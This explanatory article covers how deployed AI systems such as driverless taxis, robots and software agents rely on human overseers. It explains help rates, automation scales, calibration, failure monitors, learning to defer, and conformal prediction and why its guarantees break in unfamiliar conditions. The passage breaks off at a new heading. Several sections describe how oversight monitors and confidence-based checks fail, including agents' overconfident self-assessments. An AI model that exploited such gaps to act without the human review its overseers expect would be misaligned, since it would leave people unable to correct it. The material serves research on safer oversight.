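# Human direction of AI systems deployed in unfamiliar and changing conditions

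## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to depend on human direction?

Human direction of deployed AI systems is the advice, choices, approval or control that people supply while a system is in use. Driverless taxis and lorries rely on it, as do many robots and AI agents (AI systems with tools that let them act, such as by running code or sending messages). Builders can't train and test a system on every condition it will meet, so in many current deployments a person helps it handle the others.

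Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where a repair crew has coned off its lane. A temporary sign contradicts the permanent one behind it, and a worker with a paddle waves cars towards the oncoming lane. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) names these same elements (temporary markings, overruling signs and human sign holders) in describing where automated driving has the most difficulty. The taxi's software finds no path that it rates as safe, so it stops the car and sends camera images and a question to an operations centre. A person there checks the images and replies that the car may pass to the left of the cones. The software then plans that path and drives it.

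The field has names for most of what happened. The person is an overseer, someone who watches, guides, approves or corrects a deployed system. The software's decision to pause and ask a person a question is an escalation. The stop is a minimal risk condition, the stable state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue. The person gave remote assistance, because the software kept control of steering, braking and acceleration. Moving the car directly from a distance would have been remote driving. The number of such questions per mile, per hour or per task is the help rate.

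The answer about the cones changed what one car did on one afternoon. It didn't change the software's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds), so a second taxi that arrives an hour later may well stop and need the same answer. During training, by contrast, a person labels thousands of images of roadworks, or rates one answer above another, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the system responds differently in every later case. A company can store its overseers' answers and train the next version on them, but this doesn't happen automatically. Overseers also work under worse conditions than labellers, who can ask a colleague when they are unsure. An overseer has to answer while the car is standing in traffic, and sees only what the system transmits.

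### How conditions come to differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which builders trained or tested a system and those under which people use it. Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the right answer y, such as "lane closed". The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pair occurs. It is the product of p(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y | x), which answers are right for a given input. Either factor can change after deployment, and so can the goal by which people judge the answers.

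When p(x) changes, new or formerly rare inputs arrive, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In an invented example, a lane-reading program errs on 1% of ordinary streets and 40% of streets with roadworks. If roadworks make up 0.1% of the test drives, the measured error rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 1.04%. In a district where crews are replacing pipes and 5% of the streets have roadworks, the rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%, nearly triple the test rate, even though the program is the same and nobody misreported the test.

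A change in p(y | x) is harder to notice because the inputs look the same as before. Suppose a city bans right turns on red but puts up no signs. The camera image of a junction is the same as it was the week before, but the correct action is now to wait. The system can't detect the ban by reading the image more carefully. Somebody has to tell it, or its builders have to update its rules.

Goals can change even when the streets and traffic laws don't. If a passenger falls ill on the way to the office, the car should go to a hospital instead. Strictly, this changes the objective that designers or users set, not p(x, y), so a narrow definition of distribution shift would exclude it. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because the system is competently doing something nobody wants any more, and its road sensors can't be expected to detect the problem.

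Builders limit their exposure to all this by defining an operational design domain, which states the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a system should work by itself. Hans and Walter sort the contents of a domain into the six layers of PEGASUS, a method for testing automated driving: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital infrastructure such as network coverage. They argue that the main weakness of automated driving is in handling the temporary changes. They reason from an assumed lorry route, mostly on motorways, and don't count real stops. Hans also works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving. But the point about temporary changes does not depend on which kind of help a company should buy. The street with the burst main may be inside the domain, in the right city, on a dry day and at a permitted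 speed, and the software may still get stuck there.

### Why a system may need a person

A bystander can't tell by looking why a self-driving car has stopped. It might need a person for at least three different reasons, and these call for different remedies.

Sometimes the system has the relevant data but cannot interpret it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that wrongly classifies a shadow or a road marking as an obstacle, while a person looking at the same image sees at a glance that the car can drive on. Hand gestures from other road users pose the same kind of difficulty.

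In other cases the system reads the scene correctly, but the scene doesn't contain the fact it needs. For example, only the crew knows whether it will remove the cones in five minutes or five hours, and only the dispatcher knows that the passenger has already found another ride. Software agents have the same problem when a customer's request for a program leaves out a detail that only the customer can supply.

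A system may also be able to take a step correctly but not be allowed to take it on its own. Crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane is normally an offence, and a law or company rule may allow only a person to authorise an exception. Shi and colleagues count authorising a manoeuvre that the software has proposed as a form of remote assistance. In that case, the software has a workable plan but lacks permission to carry it out. German law provides for a Technical Supervisor who, according to Hans and Walter, is responsible for compliance with traffic law without watching the drive continuously.

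Better models can reduce the need for interpretation. Hans and Walter expect automated driving systems to learn to handle more roadworks over time, which would reduce the need for remote support. Better models can only partly make up for missing information. They may infer the missing fact from indirect signs, such as a crew packing up its tools, notice sooner that they lack something, or look up the closure in a city database. But if two states of the world produce identical inputs and call for different actions, even a very capable system must respond to both in the same way or at random, and it will sometimes be wrong. It then needs another source of information, such as a person, a sensor or a data feed.

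Authority does not grow directly with capability. A model that picks the correct manoeuvre 99.99% of the time has no more right to carry it out than one that picks it 90% of the time, until an owner, a regulator or a legislature grants that right. A long record of correct proposals does give people reason to trust a system and delegate to it, and much that needs approval today may not need it in ten years. But people may still decline to delegate for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting somebody who can answer for a death in court. A company's help rate can therefore fall because its model improved or because it loosened its rules, and an outsider cannot tell which from the rate alone.

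The burst water main combines all three. The software cannot read the worker's paddle, does not know how long the closure will last, and is not allowed to cross the line unprompted. By supplying a fact, an overseer can also take on part of the responsibility for the outcome. Shi and colleagues point out that when a remote assistant declares that an area is drivable even though the software had detected an object there, the vehicle may disregard the object and leave its operational design domain. Its collision avoidance is then no longer reliable, and they hold that the remote assistant must watch the vehicle continuously until it has passed through the area.

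### Degrees of automation

A system has a human in the loop when it cannot complete some step until a person acts. It has a human on the loop when it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. At the cones, the taxi had a human in the loop for one decision. For the twenty minutes before, it may have had a human on the loop or nobody, since monitoring is optional under the framework of Shi and colleagues while a vehicle stays inside its domain.

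Finer scales than this are decades old. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of automation in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater machines that people operate from a distance. Simplified, and in roughly the form that later researchers adopted, the levels are these:

| Level | How the computer and the person divide the work |
|---|---|
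| 1 | The person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person who asks |
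| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the person |

Level 5 puts a human in the loop, and level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop. The difference is that when the overseer does not respond, for example because they are asleep or busy with another car, the system takes the step at level 6 but not at level 5.

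However, a single number for a whole system hides differences between its functions. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately, based on a simple model of how people process information. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The taxi at the cones gathers data without help, but its analysis fails, so a person supplies the decision and the software alone turns the wheels. An email assistant might be highly automated in reading, sorting and drafting, but much less so in sending. Shi and colleagues reduce the stages to "sense", "plan" and "act". They separate remote driving from remote assistance at the "act" stage, so a person whose input goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving.

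The car industry mostly uses its own scale, SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5 by how much of the driving task the system performs on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, and when it cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a person. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to a domain.

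A Level 4 vehicle must be able to stop safely without a person, but it may still need one to set off again. Shi and colleagues quote the standard's definition of remote assistance as event-driven information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Hans and Walter note that automated vehicles can often resume by themselves after such a stop, but sometimes cannot. Level 4 sets no limit on how often a vehicle may need help, so a car that needs it once a year and a car that needs it every mile can both qualify.

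### Does novelty itself defeat AI?

A common explanation for all this help is that AI systems break down when something is new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, tests that idea fairly directly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out what these actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both in half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on that rule, so the figure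 is not an average person's score.

The scoring rewards learning with few moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level earns (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 1%. Later levels weigh more than earlier ones, and unfinished levels earn nothing. The testers cut off a run at five times the human median, when success would have earned only about 4%. Because the score depends on efficiency as well as completion, a total of 0.50% does not mean that a system solved one game in two hundred.

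That was the best frontier score at the release in March 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By 24 July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The model ran on the standard harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, keeps its notes and returns its actions, which the foundation uses to compare companies like for like. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for the small technology outlet Paktechstan, gives still higher results from December on the same harness, with 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Given the outlet, the exact figures deserve some caution, but they continue the upward trend.

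The early failure was partly due to forgetting. A system that loses track of what it worked out ten moves ago will look helpless in any unfamiliar place. When the testers let GPT-6 Astra use features OpenAI had built for it, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories, it scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% in that arrangement with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

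The games may no longer be very unfamiliar. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration, and developers can generate similar games to train on. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the jump with Opus 5, considered targeted training a plausible factor, and reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains. Human preparation can also make a large difference. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. People had in effect given their direction in advance, and it suited some situations but not others. However, the private games differ by design from the public ones, and the official scores exclude harnesses with game-specific strategies. A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that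 novelty alone defeats these systems.

Price may keep people involved even after models can do the work alone, because a company might prefer to ask a person when that is less expensive than letting its model work out the answer. The 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Those fees went to test subjects, not trained overseers, and the cost of a given level of performance may well fall.

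Evidence from robotics is more limited. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. The model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the simulated robot cannot hurt anyone.

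The games have the same limitation. Nothing on the board moves between turns, so a player never faces the taxi's problem of standing in a live lane while it works out what to do. Players learn by trying things to see what happens, and some games offer an undo key, but experimenting like that near a repair crew would be reckless. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation are the same demands that real tasks make. That is true, but real tasks also make others. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the harness provides all the information a player needs to solve each game, that the mechanics are deterministic, and that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The high scores are therefore evidence about interpretation, and about exploration where mistakes do little harm. They are little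 evidence of how a system behaves when it lacks a fact that only the repair crew has. They provide no evidence about authority, because the player may press any key the game offers and needs nobody's permission to win.

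## How can a system tell that it needs help?

Before a driverless taxi moves past a repair crew, it must decide whether to act on its own reading of the scene or stop and ask an overseer. Asking too rarely leads to mistakes that the overseer would have prevented, but asking about everything leaves the overseer with as much work as driving the taxi.

The simplest way to choose is to compare costs. Suppose a system's preferred action has a 90% chance of being right, a mistake would cost 50 minutes, and a question would take 3 minutes of somebody's time. Acting then carries an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5 minutes. Asking costs 3, so the system should ask. With p for the chance that the action is right, L for the cost of a mistake and c for the cost of a question, the rule is to ask when

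(1 − p) × L > c

With these numbers, the break-even point is p = 1 − 3/50, or 94%. At 90%, the system should still act if a mistake would waste only 20 minutes, because the expected loss would be 2 minutes, less than the 3 minutes lost by asking. Where a mistake could injure someone, L is so large that the system should ask at almost any level of doubt.

This version assumes that the answer is always right. If the overseer errs once in 25 times, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 0.04 × 50 = 5 minutes, and asking no longer has an advantage. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through a fuller case, in which a simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The robot loses 1 unit for any repair, 10 more if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the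 time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected loss is 11 − 10p from acting and 6 − 1.5p from asking, and the two are equal at p ≈ 0.59. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time expects to lose 7.0 by acting and 5.4 by asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the loss for asking a question rises from 3 to 6, the threshold drops to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

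A person is not always the best source, either. Pathak and Krishna also let the robot consult another of its own sensors for 0.5 units. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a software agent that can search old records for a missing detail before it interrupts anyone. If the records contain the detail with probability r, and each search finds it with probability a when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

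r·a·(1 − a)^k / (1 − r + r·(1 − a)^k)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an agent's target can be found (r = 0.6), and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if so (a = 0.5). The first search then has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% if the first fails, and the third 14% if both fail, so asking for help eventually becomes more useful than searching again. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. When several agents share one person, the best time to ask depends on all the questions waiting for that person.

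A system that lacks permission must ask, regardless of the cost rule's result. In the other cases, the decision depends on p, so the system needs a way to obtain a value for it.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers and language models attach a probability to each possible answer. A builder can therefore set a threshold, such as the 94% above, and have the system ask for help whenever the probability of its top answer falls below it. This works only if the probabilities match how often the system is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition of a calibrated system as one whose share of right answers at every confidence level it reports equals that level. Researchers measure departures from calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy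 in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a system reports 90% confidence on 200 images and gets 150 of them (75%) right, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

After training, builders can often correct a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a constant chosen using held-out examples, which spreads the probabilities out or draws them together. Pathak and Krishna did this for an image classifier and brought its average confidence to 0.574, close to its accuracy of 0.545.

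A calibrated system may still be useless for deciding when to ask. Imagine one that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it asks whenever its confidence is below 94%, it asks about everything. A second system is also right 80% of the time, but it correctly reports 99% for half of its cases and 61% for the other half. It can act alone on the first half and ask about the second. Rescaling the first system's confidence cannot turn it into the second system, because rescaling adds no information about which cases are hard.

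Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of conditions. The invented lane-reading program from the previous section is wrong on 1% of ordinary streets and 40% of streets with roadworks. If it always reported 98.96% confidence, it would be calibrated on test drives where roadworks are rare. On streets with roadworks, it would report the same confidence despite being only 60% accurate, so it would never ask for help.

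### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so many developers add a separate check for unfamiliarity. They may train several models on the same task and compare their outputs, which tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Or they may score each moment of a run by how far it departs from normal runs, and raise an alarm when the score passes a limit.

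*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes an alarm of this second sort for two-armed robots. The method smooths the scores over time, takes the highest value in each run, and compares it with the highest values from a set of normal runs. If the alarm limit is set at the 95th percentile of those values, at most about 5% of normal runs should set off a false alarm. Builders can set the limit without recordings of failures, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of every future failure. But the method does not limit how many real failures the monitor misses. The paper also warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings shift the data, so even the false-alarm rate does not strictly hold in use.

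Other monitors use signals from inside the robot's own network. In *SAFECAST* (2026), a small second model estimates the risk of failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *SAFECAST* changes the examples used to train and calibrate the second model to try to keep it reliable when the scenery or the wording of instructions changes.

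Failure monitors are all limited by what their sensors record. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, when an object slipped from the gripper, a classifier that used force and gripper readings identified the cause 98.6% of the time, while image classifiers levelled off at about 55%. For failures to place an object in a container, an image classifier scored 99.8%, then fell to 60.5% when the camera moved to angles outside its training set. It had learned the container's position in the image, which a test without the moved camera would not have revealed.

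Unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous, either. A taxi that has never met a pink lorry can still give it room, so an alarm would waste the overseer's time. An alarm for unfamiliar images can also miss real problems, as in the city that bans right turns on red without putting up signs, where every image looks familiar. Even an alarm that correctly predicts failure may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) restored robots to saved points in 1,562 episodes and tried different interventions from there, running 128,340 continuations in all. Some monitors that did well on the usual detection measures still made outcomes worse overall once the analysis accounted for false alarms, timing, the frequency of failures and the drawbacks of intervening.

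### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Suppose a taxi's software is right 85% of the time at roadworks and 75% of the time in fog. Its overseer is right 97% of the time at roadworks but only 78% of the time in fog, where the transmitted video is as murky as the software's own view. The 94% threshold would send both kinds of case to the overseer. If asking takes 3 minutes and a mistake loses 50, as before, then acting alone at roadworks loses an average of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 minutes, while asking loses 3 + 0.03 × 50 = 4.5. In fog, acting alone loses 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 minutes and asking loses 3 + 0.22 × 50 = 14. Asking in fog therefore adds delay, and the car may do better to wait where it is.

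Learning to defer builds this comparison into training, so that a model learns its answers and a rule for handing cases over at the same time. For an input x whose right answer is y, let h(x) be the model's answer. Let r(x) be 1 if the model hands the case to a person and 0 if it keeps it, and let c(x, y) be the cost of relying on the person. The loss that training tries to reduce is

L = 1[h(x) ≠ y] · (1 − r(x)) + c(x, y) · r(x)

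where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) sets out the same loss for a choice among several experts, who may be people or other models. The best possible rule is to hand over when

E[c(x, Y) | x] < 1 − max_y Pr(Y = y | x)

that is, when the person's expected loss on this input is lower than the model's own. Joint training also lets a model of limited size give up on the cases that the person handles well and spend its capacity on the rest.

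Training algorithms work by small adjustments, and this loss jumps between values instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore treat "hand over" as one more possible answer and minimise a smooth substitute. In its basic form it is

−log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_defer

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to the right answer, p_defer is the probability it gives to handing over, and m is the person's answer. The second term applies only to training cases that the person got right, and it pushes the model towards handing those over. They proved that the substitute is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a later proof that this can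 fail when the range of models is limited, even if that range includes a perfect one. The paper also studies losses that avoid the problem.

The values of m are hard to obtain in practice because builders need a record of how people answered many training cases, under conditions like those in which overseers will work. The rule also applies only to the conditions in that record. In a new city, for example, the software's error rate and the overseer's may both differ from the ones the model learned.

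### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction lets a builder choose a success rate and be sure of getting it, if certain conditions hold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that use a language model to plan, in a method called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

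The language model first proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, for an option not on the list. The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The method does not assume these probabilities are calibrated.

Before deployment, the builders collect N example situations and mark the right option in each. For each example, they compute a calibration score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model rated that option as unlikely. They choose a tolerated failure rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the quantile, q.

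In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there is more than one, it shows them to a person, who picks one or halts the operation.

With nine calibration examples and a tolerated failure rate of 20%, the sorted scores might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.80. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth score, 0.62, and the cut-off for keeping an option is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.43 to the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If there is only one bowl and the model gives it 0.85, only that option stays in the set and the robot acts.

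The guarantee follows from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than q, so the right option stays in the set with a probability of at least 80%. This holds even if the model is poor. A worse model produces larger sets, so the system asks for help more often, as Ren and colleagues found when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task. The help rate rose from 67% to 86%, and the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

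Labelling the 400 calibration examples for the KnowNo experiments took between an hour and a half and four hours. In a simulation with vague instructions such as "a few blocks", KnowNo stayed closer to its 85% target than the alternatives. One alternative, Simple Set, uses the model's probabilities without calibration and adds options until their probabilities sum to the required level. At some success rates, KnowNo asked for help up to 24 percentage points less often. In the physical tests, one robot sorted toy food by a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75%, and another handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

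| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Help made a large difference, but the robots needed a lot of it. The sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its trials. In the kitchen, the plans met the target but the completed tasks did not, because the guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately.

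The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a robot could keep the right option in 99% of common cases and only 10% of rare ones and still meet its target. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), a guarantee held over the original mix of images but not for each class separately, and it failed when the mix changed.

### Why the guarantee fails in new conditions

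Counting places in a ranking works only if the new situation is drawn from the same source as the calibration examples, which is not true of a taxi at unforeseen roadworks. Suppose that in an unfamiliar kitchen half of the right options score above the 0.62 cutoff. The set then includes the right option only 50% of the time, instead of the guaranteed 80%, and the robot may not ask for help any more often than before. If the model is confidently wrong, the set contains a single wrong option, and the robot carries it out without asking.

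*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) measured this with a system that translates a robot's instructions into formal logic, one piece at a time. If the main language model leaves more than one candidate for a piece, the system consults a second model, and it asks a person only if more than one candidate is in both models' sets. The researchers calibrated the system on delivery and transport jobs, then tested it on similar jobs and on unfamiliar ones such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring a building.

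| Target | Success, familiar jobs | Jobs with a question | Success, unfamiliar jobs | Jobs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 95% target, the system got about one unfamiliar job in five wrong and asked for help in about one in thirty. Most errors occurred because the right option was missing from at least one model's set. The system asked so rarely partly because it used a second model. Without it, the system needed a person in 30% or more of the familiar jobs. The researchers didn't report results without the second model for the unfamiliar jobs.

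The same failure appears in checks on mathematical reasoning. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) calibrated such a check on one set of arithmetic problems and applied it to another. The error risk was 14.8%, against a target of 5%, although it stayed near the target when the two sets were swapped. A builder can also cause the shift by changing how a model runs, even if its tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks fixed for eight small language models and varied their temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, and their quantization, the rounding of parameters to save memory. These changes disrupted the calibration, so an ordinary software update could invalidate a guarantee.

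*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a limit on the damage when the inputs change. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions (the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event), then the right option stays in the set with a probability of at least

1 − ε − d − 1/(n + 1)

for n calibration examples. With many examples and d = 0.15, a 95% guarantee becomes one of about 80%. The trouble is that a builder can't calculate d for a street no car has visited. Actual losses may be smaller than the limit allows. *C-GRPO* found coverage well above it even on very different questions, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that specially trained robot planners kept to their 95% level on unfamiliar missions. A guarantee may thus survive a shift, but nobody can know this in advance from the calibration data alone.

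### Repairs and what they assume

When only the mix of inputs has changed, builders can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes weighting each example by how much more common its input is in deployment than in calibration. The method needs correct weights and the right answer for each input to stay the same, so it can't account for the new ban on right turns. The relevant examples may also be too rare to reweight. If roadworks make up 0.1% of test drives and 5% of streets in the new district, each roadworks example should count 50 times, but a calibration set of 400 would contain fewer than one on average.

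Builders can also allow for distribution shift in advance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses robust conformal prediction, which tightens the calibration so that the guarantee holds for every shift up to a stated size. Someone has to choose that size. A larger value produces larger prediction sets and more requests for help, but if the value is too small, the real shift may exceed it and the guarantee may not hold.

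Recalibration during use avoids both guesses. Its origin is *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which adjusts the tolerated error rate after every case. A close relative, quantile tracking, adjusts the threshold itself:

q_new = q_old + γ × (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the right answer fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerated error rate, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss raises q by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over time the miss rate settles at about one in ten, however the data change.

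The rule requires the right answer after every case, and overseers don't supply that. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rule to occasional feedback. The adapted version updates only when a person shows the robot the right action, and it divides the size of each update by the probability of getting that feedback. The robot asks for help when the range of plausible actions becomes wide. In simulation, the expert guided the robot about 20% of the time, and this rose to about 60% in the same episode that the expert changed the goal. A robot that relied on disagreement among several models stayed near 30%. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the new method did about as well as the older ones. A real robot arm wiping a whiteboard asked for much more help after the expert switched from straight strokes to zigzags.

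This guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate. An average of 10% permits 100 mistakes in a row if 900 successes follow, and the first mistakes in a new place happen before the threshold has moved. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot deployments are finite. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) shortens the delay by also revising how the system uses past errors, but its guarantee is still long-run. Someone must also reveal the right answers, which would arrive very slowly for a taxi that asks one question a day.

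*Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) presents a method that learns in advance how to update the calibration for each new input. On mathematics problems unlike its training data, the method let a model stop reasoning early and save 67.0% of the computation, compared with 24.8% for a fixed calibration, while errors stayed low. This result may not carry over to deciding when to ask a person for help, because the tests used text problems with checkable answers and the decision was when to stop computing.

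### Language models' stated confidence

Many software agents don't expose the model's internal probabilities, so developers have the model state how sure it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. After a model changed the code, a fresh copy of the same model reviewed the change and estimated the chance that it worked.

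| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Errors of this size reverse the decision about whether to ask for review. If a faulty change wastes 60 minutes and a human review takes 20, the GPT model's estimate implies an expected loss of 0.27 × 60 = 16 minutes, so the agent submits its work unreviewed. The true expected loss is 0.65 × 60 = 39 minutes, which is longer than the review would take.

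Rescaling cut the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but did not help distinguish good changes from bad ones. When a success and a failure were picked at random, the success had the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figures for the other two models were 55% and 51%. Estimates made before starting work did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the differences could be due to chance. During the work, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and it fell on tasks the model went on to solve as well as on those it failed. With an instruction to look for bugs, the share of failed changes that received a high estimate fell from 72% to 45%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their estimates may be more accurate.

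Pathak and Krishna tested six small open models that read images, in a simulation with about 35 test cases per type of failure. Qwen2.5-VL stated a confidence of 50 for every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 stated 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. For six combinations of model and failure type, Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list of options to the beginning. In three of the six, use of that option fell from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also ignored the cost of asking a question. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, and Llama 3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases, whether a question cost 1 unit or 10. Larger models may behave differently. Pathak and Krishna conclude that builders should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and on stated costs, rather than on the model's own confidence.

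That advice is sound where someone has measured the system's accuracy, but new conditions have no such measurement. Stated confidence would still be valuable there if it ranked tasks correctly, even if it were otherwise inaccurate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeds their success rate but has some use for ranking. Tools can make the overconfidence worse, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) traces part of it to noisy evidence from web search. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training an agent with rewards for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome produced a usable early warning without lowering its success rate. The evidence comes mainly from a 7-billion-parameter model in two text-based environments. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks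 it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong.

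## Do current AI agents ask at the right moments?

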